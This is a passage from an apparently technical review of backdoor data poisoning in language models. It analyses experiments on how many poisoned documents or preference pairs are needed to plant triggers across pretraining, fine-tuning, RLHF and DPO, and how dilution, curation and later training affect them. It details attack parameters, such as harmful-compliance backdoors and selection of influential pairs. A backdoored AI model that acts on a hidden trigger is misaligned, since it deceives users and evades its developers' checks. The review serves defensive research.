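Wang and colleagues tested this on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they used as a text classifier, with three datasets and four kinds of trigger. The defence cut the average attack success rate from 93.41% to 11.20%, while accuracy on clean text fell only from 92.74% to 91.89%. Some of the remaining 11% is ordinary misclassification, which also occurs in models trained without poisoned data. The defence found the planted trigger in every run. On a dataset of offensive posts, it also flagged three common insults, because those words do predict the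 label "offensive".

They give a mathematical argument for why repetition matters. With probability 1 − δ, a model's error on new triggered inputs exceeds its error on the triggered training examples by less than

ε = √((ln d + ln(1/δ)) / (2Nₑ))

where Nₑ is the number of training examples that contain the trigger and d is the number of possible models that training could produce. As Nₑ grows, ε shrinks, so a trigger that the model has learned from many examples should also work on new inputs. Wang and colleagues conclude that duplication is necessary for a backdoor, but the formula doesn't establish that. It puts a ceiling on the error, and a high ceiling does not mean that the error is high. Their better evidence is an experiment with 6,920 film reviews, in which 25 or fewer poisoned examples gave an attack success rate below 50%.

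The method has had little testing on models that generate text. Wang and colleagues report one such experiment, in which the method cut the attack success rate from 44.5% to zero on the chat model Alpaca 7B with 1% of the instruction examples poisoned. No independent test appears to have been published since. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), which proposes a different defence, notes that a related approach, filtering words by how strongly they correlate with a label, works only for classification because other training data has no labels. The 2024 method's central check was also designed around a fixed set of labels, and free text needs a different definition of the payload.

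Scale is a bigger obstacle, because the defence selects candidates by rate, while Nₑ in the formula is a count. The difference hardly matters in a dataset of 6,920 reviews, where 0.5% is about 35 examples. But in Olmo 3's final pretraining mix of 3.87 billion documents, 0.5% is more than 19 million, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents. A threshold low enough to include those 250 would also admit an enormous number of ordinary words and phrases, and the defence would have to test each one on a trained model before retraining the model.

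## Dilution with clean data: the 250-document experiments

Some poisoned documents will get through curation, but the much larger volume of clean text in a training set might dilute their effect. Earlier pretraining studies assumed that it would, and gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents.

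### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The experiments used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the model in a 2022 study of how best to use a fixed computing budget. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount of text, making eight combinations of model size and data. Each combination was trained with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and each of the 24 resulting set-ups was run with three random seeds.

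The payload was gibberish after a trigger, which they measured by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln pₖ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the output and pₖ is the probability of the k-th token given everything before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test texts with and without the trigger, and measured the difference in perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success, because the output is noticeably degraded at that level.

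The threshold is a judgement, but a different choice would make little difference to the results. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, it did not rise in any set-up. Because the measure is an average, it doesn't show the share of test texts on which the backdoor worked, as an attack success rate would.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poisoning rates, as shares of tokens, were roughly these:

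| Model | Training tokens | Rate with 100 documents (failed) | Rate with 250 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0008% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
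| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

The clearest comparison comes from the 600-million-parameter model, which did not learn the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.0028% (100 documents in 6 billion tokens) but did at 0.0018% (250 documents in 24 billion). If the rate decided the outcome, the higher rate should have been the one that produced the backdoor.

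The learning curves support the same conclusion. In its own account of the study, Anthropic plotted them against the number of poisoned documents a model had seen so far. For the smallest model, perplexity began to climb after roughly 150 to 250 documents, whether the training set was half the standard size, the standard size or double it. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it began to climb after about 100 to 125.

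These curves also show that "near-constant" is fair but "constant" would be too strong. The experiment tested only three counts, so the minimum number of documents needed could vary between 100 and 250 across model sizes without changing which runs succeeded. The curves suggest that it does vary somewhat, with larger models needing fewer documents.

### Why the count could matter more than the rate

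A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of training text. A poisoned document makes the model more likely to produce the payload after the trigger. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence about what should follow it and may do little to reverse that change. This would explain why adding more clean documents makes so little difference, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

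Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger model may need fewer poisoned documents, because larger models generally learn more from each example, and that this could offset any weakening from the extra clean text. Their main comparison can't separate the two effects, because the larger models were also trained on more data. Only the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were each trained on different amounts of text, and for these a fourfold increase in data barely changed the number of poisoned documents needed. Both effects may have influenced that number across the 20-fold increase between the smallest and the largest model.

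Other studies support the idea that larger models are easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure, although the Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend. Some of those tests did not involve a trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports higher attack success in larger models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the amount of data could not have caused the difference.

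### Doubling the data and halving it

Souly and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter model on 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens, so those runs can illustrate how dilution differs from subsampling.

| | Tokens | Poison count | Poisoning rate (tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0011% | Backdoor learned |
| Dilution: double the data | 80 billion | 250 | 0.0005% | Backdoor learned |
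| Subsampling: keep a random half | 20 billion | about 125 | about 0.0011% | Unknown |

The backdoor still worked with twice as much data. A random half of the data would contain about 125 of the 250 poisoned documents, and almost always between 100 and 150. On 20 billion tokens, 100 poisoned documents failed to create the backdoor and 250 succeeded, so these runs don't show whether 125 would be enough.

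The learning curves do not show how a model trained on only 125 poisoned documents would behave. For this model the climb began after about 100 to 200 poisoned documents, a range that includes 125. But a model that has seen 125 of its 500 poisoned documents is only a quarter of the way through training. It differs from a finished model that received 125 in total in its general ability and usually in its learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters.

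Even if subsampling worked as a defence, the developer would also lose half of the clean text. Training twice on the remaining half would restore the length of the run, but the model would then see each surviving poisoned document twice. Souly and colleagues did not test that case either.

### Language switching and poison packed into batches

Gibberish is an unusually crude payload, so Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with the backdoor that makes Pythia switch from English to German. They resumed training from the middle of Pythia's original run and continued for 300 batches of 1,024 text sequences, with 0.1% to 5% of the sequences poisoned, or about 300 to 15,000 examples. Runs with very different poisoning rates had similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned examples.

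The main exception was the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch. When that share was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. The runs tested shares of 10%, 25% and 50%, with poison in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch. The spacing between poisoned batches made almost no difference.

Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a backdoor's success depends on the number of separate updates that include poison. About 5,000 poisoned sequences produce 50 such updates if each batch is 10% poison, but only 10 if each batch is 50% poison. Souly and colleagues do not expect realistic attacks to put many poisoned examples in one batch. If they are right, the hypothesis matters mainly for interpreting other experiments, because a laboratory test with heavily poisoned batches will overstate how many examples a backdoor needs.

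The researchers also tested whether earlier training on clean data makes a model harder to poison. They took versions of Pythia from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each one, at the same learning rate, on up to ten batches of only poisoned examples. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, and the fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

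### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

The fine-tuning experiments used a more harmful payload. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples separately and ran each setting five times. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

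They then searched by computer for a simple equation that fits the results. For Llama it was

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−(0.86^β))

where n is the number of training examples and β is the poison count. Putting numbers into it shows where dilution still has some effect:

| Poison count | Predicted ASR, 1,000 examples | Predicted ASR, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
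| 50 | 86% | 85% |

Diluting the poisoned data a hundredfold with clean data weakens a backdoor that was barely working but has little effect on a well-established one. The corresponding equation for Pythia's pretraining doesn't include dataset size.

The general shape of these equations is more reliable than their constants. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions fit equally well. With its published constants, for example, their equation for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts an 80% attack success rate with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but reaching that rate in the actual runs took between 50 and 90. They did these runs through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with language switching as the payload. The range of 50 to 90 covers datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so the finding that dataset size hardly matters does not depend on the equation.

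GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains the model, but the learning rate may be part of the explanation. In the language-switching task with 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. This was a far larger effect than that of a hundredfold change in clean data, so a minimum count found with one training recipe may not apply to another.

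The Llama experiment tested dilution only with harmless requests. For every poisoned example, the training set also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These were the clean examples that most resembled the poison. Because they always matched it one for one, the experiment could not show the effect of changing their number relative to the poisoned examples.

### Clean training after the poison

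In all the dilution experiments, the clean data was mixed in with the poison, and about 100,000 clean examples made little difference to the attack success rate. When Souly and colleagues instead put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Poison placed at the end of fine-tuning, after the clean data, worked well if there were at least 100 examples, but 20 examples had no effect. The same number at the beginning left a backdoor that later clean training did not completely remove. Souly and colleagues infer that the clean fine-tuning had made the model harder to poison, but say they have no good explanation for this. When they let the learning rate fall during training, as developers often do, poison at the end was much less effective.

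During pretraining, the backdoor faded more slowly. In one test, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five poisoned batches shortly before the end of its run, then finished on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the last.

In a second test, Souly and colleagues started from three models that had learned the backdoor almost perfectly from different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. The backdoor weakened in all three over at least 1,700 clean batches, but at different speeds. One model's attack success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 batches, so a single decay rate can't describe this pattern. The researchers decline to predict from three cases which backdoors will last. The 1,700 batches contain about 3.6 billion tokens,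 or 1.2% of Pythia's full training run, so the test covers only the beginning of the decay.

The order of training matters a great deal for poison collected from the web. If poisoned pages are scattered randomly through the pretraining data, the model trains on them until pretraining is nearly over, so it gets a long stretch of cleaner data only in the later stages.

Souly and colleagues ran a limited test of such a stage, using 2,000 examples in which the model had to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack success rate on Pythia almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples were enough to weaken the backdoor sharply, and with at least 100 the rate fell below 30%, though not to zero.

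This was an easy test for the defender because the examples trained the model directly against the payload. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists would not know which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues also did not report trying to bring the behaviour back with further training, so the low rates could mean that the backdoor was either suppressed or removed. They say they have not assessed whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training.

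### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

The Llama experiments used a fixed ratio of poisoned examples to the clean examples most similar to them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) varied this ratio and found that adding such clean examples can make a backdoor stronger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present. When trained on these alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the trigger, it answered 72.0% of triggered prompts in German and none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German, so the extra training time was not the cause.

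Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with the behaviour. Clean examples of the same task show that it isn't the task. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean examples. With unlimited clean data, L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned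 examples and 0.25 for 500.

In this model, the poison count sets a ceiling, and adding clean data never lowers L, however small the poisoning rate becomes. That fits the finding of Souly and colleagues, but Clarke and colleagues call the model a simplified hypothesis, and one of their own results contradicts it. At very low poisoning rates, more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. This weakening can't be a general rule, because in pretraining the backdoor still worked with 250 documents spread over far more than 250 batches.

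The kind of clean data also mattered. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the matching examples with general instructions and answers, the model gave no German responses. When they replaced half, the rate of German responses fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on the source of the answers. At least about 500 poisoned examples were needed, even with 100,000 matching clean ones.

All of these language-model results come from fine-tuning two small models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Developers who check suspicious data by training a test model on one batch of purchased examples may find nothing, even when the same examples would create a backdoor in the full mixture.

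### When the rate does matter

Some studies have found that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on a general preference with no trigger, and found that success followed the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. The missing trigger could explain the difference, because without one, clean and poisoned examples teach conflicting responses to the same kinds of prompt, so each clean example weakens the poison's effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because in RLHF a backdoor with a trigger also failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

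The rate also governs how much poison damages a model's ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They did not test a backdoor. The results approximately followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If a were 1, diluting the poison tenfold would cut the damage tenfold, and if a were 2, a hundredfold. Dilution therefore does protect general quality, which is what developers normally monitor. It would also make a backdoor harder to notice from any side effects on clean text, without necessarily weakening the backdoor.

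### Longer training runs and harder payloads

The largest model in the 250-document experiments trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion, nearly 23 times as many, and at that scale 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies found harder to instil than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also put their documents straight into the training data, so the count of 250 does not allow for any that curation would remove.

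The evidence on harder payloads comes mostly from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data. But none of their 161 runs with a more complicated harmful payload succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. For a covert political loyalty, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports activation rates between 55.5% and 64.5% at three poisoning rates.

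*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, describes the closest test at the scale of current training runs. The models' developers included harmless language-switching triggers in trillions of tokens of pretraining data so that other researchers could study them. The triggers worked in over 89% of tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and over 98% on the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned examples, about 100 times as many as in the 250-document runs. The result therefore shows that a backdoor can form in a training run of that length, but not how few examples it would take.

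## Poisoned examples in preference data

Preference fine-tuning gives outsiders another way to tamper with a model, because annotators, and sometimes ordinary users, decide which of two answers is better. In most experiments on this stage, a poisoned example is a pair with the worse answer marked as better. Developers also use clean preference data to try to remove backdoors introduced in earlier stages.

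### How a mislabelled pair changes a model

In RLHF, the pair first affects the reward model, which trains by lowering the quantity

−ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where x is the prompt, y₊ is the answer marked as better, y₋ is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the score of y₊ rises above that of y₋, so a mislabelled pair teaches the reward model to score the worse answer higher. If the mislabelled pairs all contain a trigger, the reward model can learn to reverse its judgement only when the trigger is present.

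A poisoned label affects the language model only indirectly, through the reward model. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the language model writes itself, and it penalizes moving too far from the starting model. A corrupted reward model therefore has an effect only if the language model sometimes writes the kind of answer that the poisoning has made score well.

DPO applies the label to the language model directly. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, write its loss for one pair as

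L = −ln σ(β · ln[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β · ln[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)])

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before preference fine-tuning gives to the same answer. A smaller value of the constant β lets the model drift further from that copy. The other symbols mean the same as before.

The margin, h, is the expression inside σ. It is positive if training has favoured y₊ over y₋. Reversing the label swaps the two answers and turns h into −h, so the training step pushes the model in the opposite direction. The push has strength 1 − σ(h) for a correct label and σ(h) for a reversed one. These are equal at the start, when h is 0. As the model learns from the correctly labelled pairs, each correct pair pushes less and each mislabelled pair pushes more.

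Suppose, as a simplification, that the same pair occurs 100 times and five of the copies are mislabelled. Training settles at σ(h) = 0.95, where the gradients from the correct and mislabelled copies cancel. Each of the 95 correct copies then has a weight of 0.05, and each of the five mislabelled copies has a weight of 0.95. Training would settle at the same value with 5,000 wrong labels in 100,000. So without a trigger, the poisoning rate should determine the outcome, and adding correct pairs should weaken the poison.

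When the poisoning uses a trigger, every pair that contains the trigger has a reversed label. Correctly labeled pairs therefore counteract the poisoning only to the extent that the model treats prompts with and without the trigger alike. The same is true of the reward model in RLHF, whose loss has the same form.

### 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the chat model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether a backdoor planted with mislabelled pairs could survive the entire RLHF process. The payload was compliance with any harmful request, which is broader than in earlier work. They poisoned a random share of about 42,500 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

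The table shows how often the reward models gave the safer answer the higher score when the trigger was present.

| Poisoning rate (pairs) | Approximate poison count | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
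| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, both reward models favoured the harmful answer in more than half of the triggered pairs. At 5%, the reversal was almost complete. A complete reversal would lower a reward model's accuracy from 73% to 27%. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed at any poisoning rate, so an ordinary test of the reward model would have missed the problem.

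Rando and Tramèr then trained chat models against the poisoned 7B reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Each chat model answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored the answers. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and was stronger at 10%. Lower rates corrupted the reward model but did not produce the backdoor in the chat models in a single pass over the data.

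The most likely reason for the tenfold gap is that PPO can reward only what the model writes. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests rarely produces a harmful answer, so the corrupted reward model has little to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr note that a higher poisoning rate helps the attack by making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements and by putting more triggered prompts into the reinforcement learning stage. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates some wrong labels because human annotators often disagree.

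In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for the first explanation, although their poison had no trigger. They tried to make a model mention a company or group favourably or unfavourably. Instead of using PPO, they had the model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one that the poisoned reward model scored highest. The poisoning succeeded whenever the model produced the intended mentions in more than 5.3% of its answers before this stage. In one case, such mentions rose from 12% of answers to 67% after one round and 99% after two. Reinforcement learning can thus quickly amplify a poisoned preference if the model already produces the behaviour some of the time.

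The reinforcement learning stage also made the backdoor broader. When Rando and Tramèr used only SFT on data with 5% or 10% poison, the backdoor did not extend to new prompts and topics, but with PPO it did. When they poisoned only conversations about one harmful topic, a lower rate of 3% was enough, but the backdoor worked mainly on that topic.

### Does the rate matter more than the count?

At a 3% poisoning rate, a second epoch of PPO (another pass over the same prompts) produced a working backdoor. It was weaker than the one produced by a single epoch at 5%, even though the model had processed more triggered prompts (about 2,550, counting repeats, compared with about 2,130). Rando and Tramèr therefore suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts. Souly and colleagues found the opposite in pretraining and SFT.

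The comparison is weak evidence that the poisoning rate matters. The second epoch repeated only the reinforcement learning, so the reward model had still been trained on 3% poison. It scored the safer answer higher in 38.2% of triggered pairs, against 28.2% for the reward model in the 5% run, and this difference alone could explain the weaker backdoor. Repeating a prompt also differs from adding a new one. When Fu and colleagues trained one resistant model for up to five epochs on the same poisoned preference data, the payload's frequency rose by less than ten percentage points.

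The dataset was also the same size throughout, so a rate of 5% always meant about 2,127 pairs. A threshold between 1,701 and 2,127 pairs fits the results just as well as one between 4% and 5%.

If the poisoning rate does matter in RLHF, the payload may be part of the reason. Producing gibberish after a trigger conflicts with little that the model learns from clean documents. But in preference data with a poisoning rate of 5%, there are 19 clean pairs that favor safe answers to harmful requests for every poisoned pair that favors harmful answers. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning of Llama, that ratio was always one to one. Closely related clean examples like these strengthened a backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' SFT experiments, though, so they may not weaken one here.

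### DPO compared with PPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same dataset to poison Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters through DPO. They report that poisoning as little as 0.5% of the pairs was enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO. However, they took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr, who put the threshold at 5%, and did not rerun the experiment.

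The 0.5% also applies only to pairs selected for their influence on training. The table compares these with random pairs for Llama 2 after five epochs. The reward gap is the difference between a clean reward model's scores for answers with and without the trigger, and the GPT-4 rating measures harmfulness from 1 to 5. Higher numbers mean a stronger backdoor.

| Poisoning rate (pairs) | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, selected | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected |
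|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning random pairs had almost no effect at 1% and a clear effect at 4%. Rando and Tramèr's main experiments also used random pairs, so with random selection DPO needed about as much poison as PPO. The advantage came from selecting influential pairs, which required the whole dataset and a model already trained on a clean version of it. An annotator who contributes a few hundred pairs would normally have neither. The most influential pairs also differed between models, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two.

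Choosing which examples to poison may help an attacker less against RLHF than against DPO. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the most harmful conversations instead of random ones, the results for the reward model were similar. However, their selection criterion differed from the one in the DPO study, so the two studies cannot show that DPO is more sensitive to selection in general.

Both studies judged success by the average harmfulness of the triggered answers, using 224 prompts in Rando and Tramèr and 200 in Pathmanathan and colleagues. Neither study set a cutoff for success or reported the share of triggered prompts that produced a harmful answer, so neither threshold corresponds to a particular attack success rate. Selected pairs at a rate of 0.5% did about as much damage as random pairs at 4%, but this does not mean that the backdoor worked every time, and the scores were well below those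 for selected pairs at 5%.

The DPO experiments also support the argument that a trigger makes poisoning easier. Random pairs with a trigger had more effect than selected pairs without one. Without a trigger, it took a 25% poisoning rate with selected pairs to match the effect of a 50% rate with random pairs.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) suggests on theoretical grounds that DPO may sometimes be harder to poison than RLHF. It compares how much poisoned data each method needs before a model adopts a chosen target behaviour. The further the target is from the starting model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the starting model, relative to RLHF. The analysis does not include a backdoor trigger and relies on simplified mathematical models, but it is a reason not to treat the 0.5% and 4% figures as a general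 ranking of the two methods.

### Twenty-two models and two kinds of payload

Fu and colleagues tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using a trigger in every test and DPO in most. In one task, the backdoor was meant to make the model mention a particular company, politician or political topic, and they poisoned 3% of 160,800 preference pairs, or about 4,800. In the other, it was meant to make the model's answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, and they poisoned 5% of about 62,000 pairs, or 3,098.

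For the first task, they measured how much more often the triggered model mentioned the target than a clean model did. The increase, averaged over four targets, ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. A threshold found on one model is therefore weak evidence about another. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family, so size did not explain the difference.

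A separate reward model scored the answers for the second task. Scores for helpfulness and instruction-following fell most. In Llama-3-8B, the trigger lowered the helpfulness score by 48 points from the clean model's score of about 64, and the honesty score by 7 points from about 71. Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2% of their clean results on both tasks.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% in the first task and fitted the results with

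ln f = a · r + b

where f is the share of answers that mention the target, r is the poisoning rate as a fraction of pairs, and a and b are constants for each model and target. For the model Phi-2 and the carmaker Tesla, a is 93.94 and b is −7.22, so each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 2.6.

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially, but this equation does not support that. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 160 pairs, it predicts that the share of answers mentioning Tesla rises only from 0.073% to 0.080%. In some cases it also gives impossible results at higher rates, such as mentions of Donald Trump in more than 100% of Llama-3-8B's answers once the rate exceeds about 2.7%. The curves show that the effect grows steeply with more poison, but because the dataset size was fixed, they do not show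 whether the growth depends on the proportion of poisoned pairs or their number.

Differences between preference-learning methods were mostly small. On the second task with Llama-2-7B, the average loss was 30.0 points with DPO and between 27.6 and 28.6 with SimPO, SLiC-HF and rDPO. rDPO corrects for mislabelled pairs, but it may have helped so little because it treats the errors as random, whereas poisoned labels are wrong whenever the trigger appears. The backdoor was weaker with IPO, where the loss was 22.7 points. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of widening it without limit, and Fu and colleagues think that this partly prevents overfitting to the poison. However, poisoning also changed the model's untriggered answers more with IPO than with any other method.

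The stage of training mattered much more than the choice of method. When Fu and colleagues put the poison for the first task in the SFT data instead of the preference data, the average increase in mentions rose from 3.6 to 86.4 percentage points for Phi-2 and from 42.5 to 95.3 for Llama-3-8B.

They tested a defence that filters the training data, keeping only the 10% of pairs with the best instruction-following scores. It cut the loss of helpfulness from 48.0 to 8.4 points in Llama-3-8B and from 50.2 to 6.4 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Screening the finished model's answers for unsafe content made almost no difference, probably because unhelpful answers are rarely unsafe.

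Much of the filter's success may come from the loss of data. Keeping a random tenth of the pairs would also leave only about 310 of the 3,098 poisoned pairs, at an unchanged rate of 5%, and would shorten the training run to a tenth. Fu and colleagues compared the filtered data only with the full set. A run on a random tenth would show how much of the benefit came from subsampling alone.

### A preference that rarely shows in the answers

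In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference pairs used in DPO to teach two models to express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI. They checked whether each model gave the poisoned answer in a training pair a higher probability than its alternative, and separately measured how often the model expressed the negative view when answering new prompts.

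| | Pythia-2.8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the poisoned answer in a training pair | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| Attack success rate on new prompts | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |

A preference test compares two finished texts, but a model writing an answer chooses among an enormous number of possible texts. Suppose a model gives the poisoned answer a probability of one in a million and the alternative one in 100,000. If DPO lowers the alternative to one in 10 million and leaves the poisoned answer unchanged, the preference reverses, but the model is no more likely to write the poisoned answer than before. This change lowers the DPO loss because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other.

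SFT trains the model to make the target answer itself more probable, and Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest that this explains why their SFT experiments were more successful. Those experiments, on other tasks and models, had attack success rates of 82% to 100% with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned.

The first row of the table covers pairs from the training set and the second covers new prompts, so part of the gap could also be a failure to generalise. Testing preferences on new pairs would separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so the difference between 30% and 7% may be partly due to chance.

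In RLHF, a poisoning rate of 0.5% corrupted the reward model, but the chat model's answers changed only at 5%. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports a similar but smaller gap for poisoning without a trigger. After DPO on 2,000 pairs, 10% of them poisoned, the effect was 11% on multiple-choice answers but only 5% on open-ended ones. Tests that ask a model to choose between given answers will tend to overstate how often users would encounter the payload.

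### Diluting poisoned pairs with clean ones

Dilution should help against poison without a trigger, because correct pairs directly oppose the mislabelled ones. In theoretical work by Nika and colleagues, the number of poisoned pairs needed to impose a behaviour depends partly on the size of the clean dataset. Fine-tuning results from Draganov and colleagues also suggest that dilution helps, although they did not use preference pairs.

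The evidence does not show whether adding clean preference pairs weakens a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all varied the poisoning rate within datasets of fixed size, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with the rate. Recent work on mislabelled pairs without a trigger has the same design. *TPO* (2026), for example, reverses the labels on 10% to 40% of the pairs in one dataset. Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned SFT examples constant while adding clean ones, but none of these experiments did the same with preference pairs.

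In one run, Rando and Tramèr added pairs that people had rated for helpfulness, but they used a poisoning rate of 3%, at which the backdoor had already failed to work. The run therefore could not show whether the extra pairs would weaken a working backdoor by dilution.

The closest comparison comes from Baumgärtner and colleagues, again without a trigger. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs, in the same mixture of types, to each of two datasets, making up 4.6% of the smaller and about 0.6% of the larger. The reward model then favoured the poisoned answer over a good clean answer in 87.8% of tests for the smaller dataset and 78.7% for the larger, a modest difference given that the poisoning rates differed eightfold.

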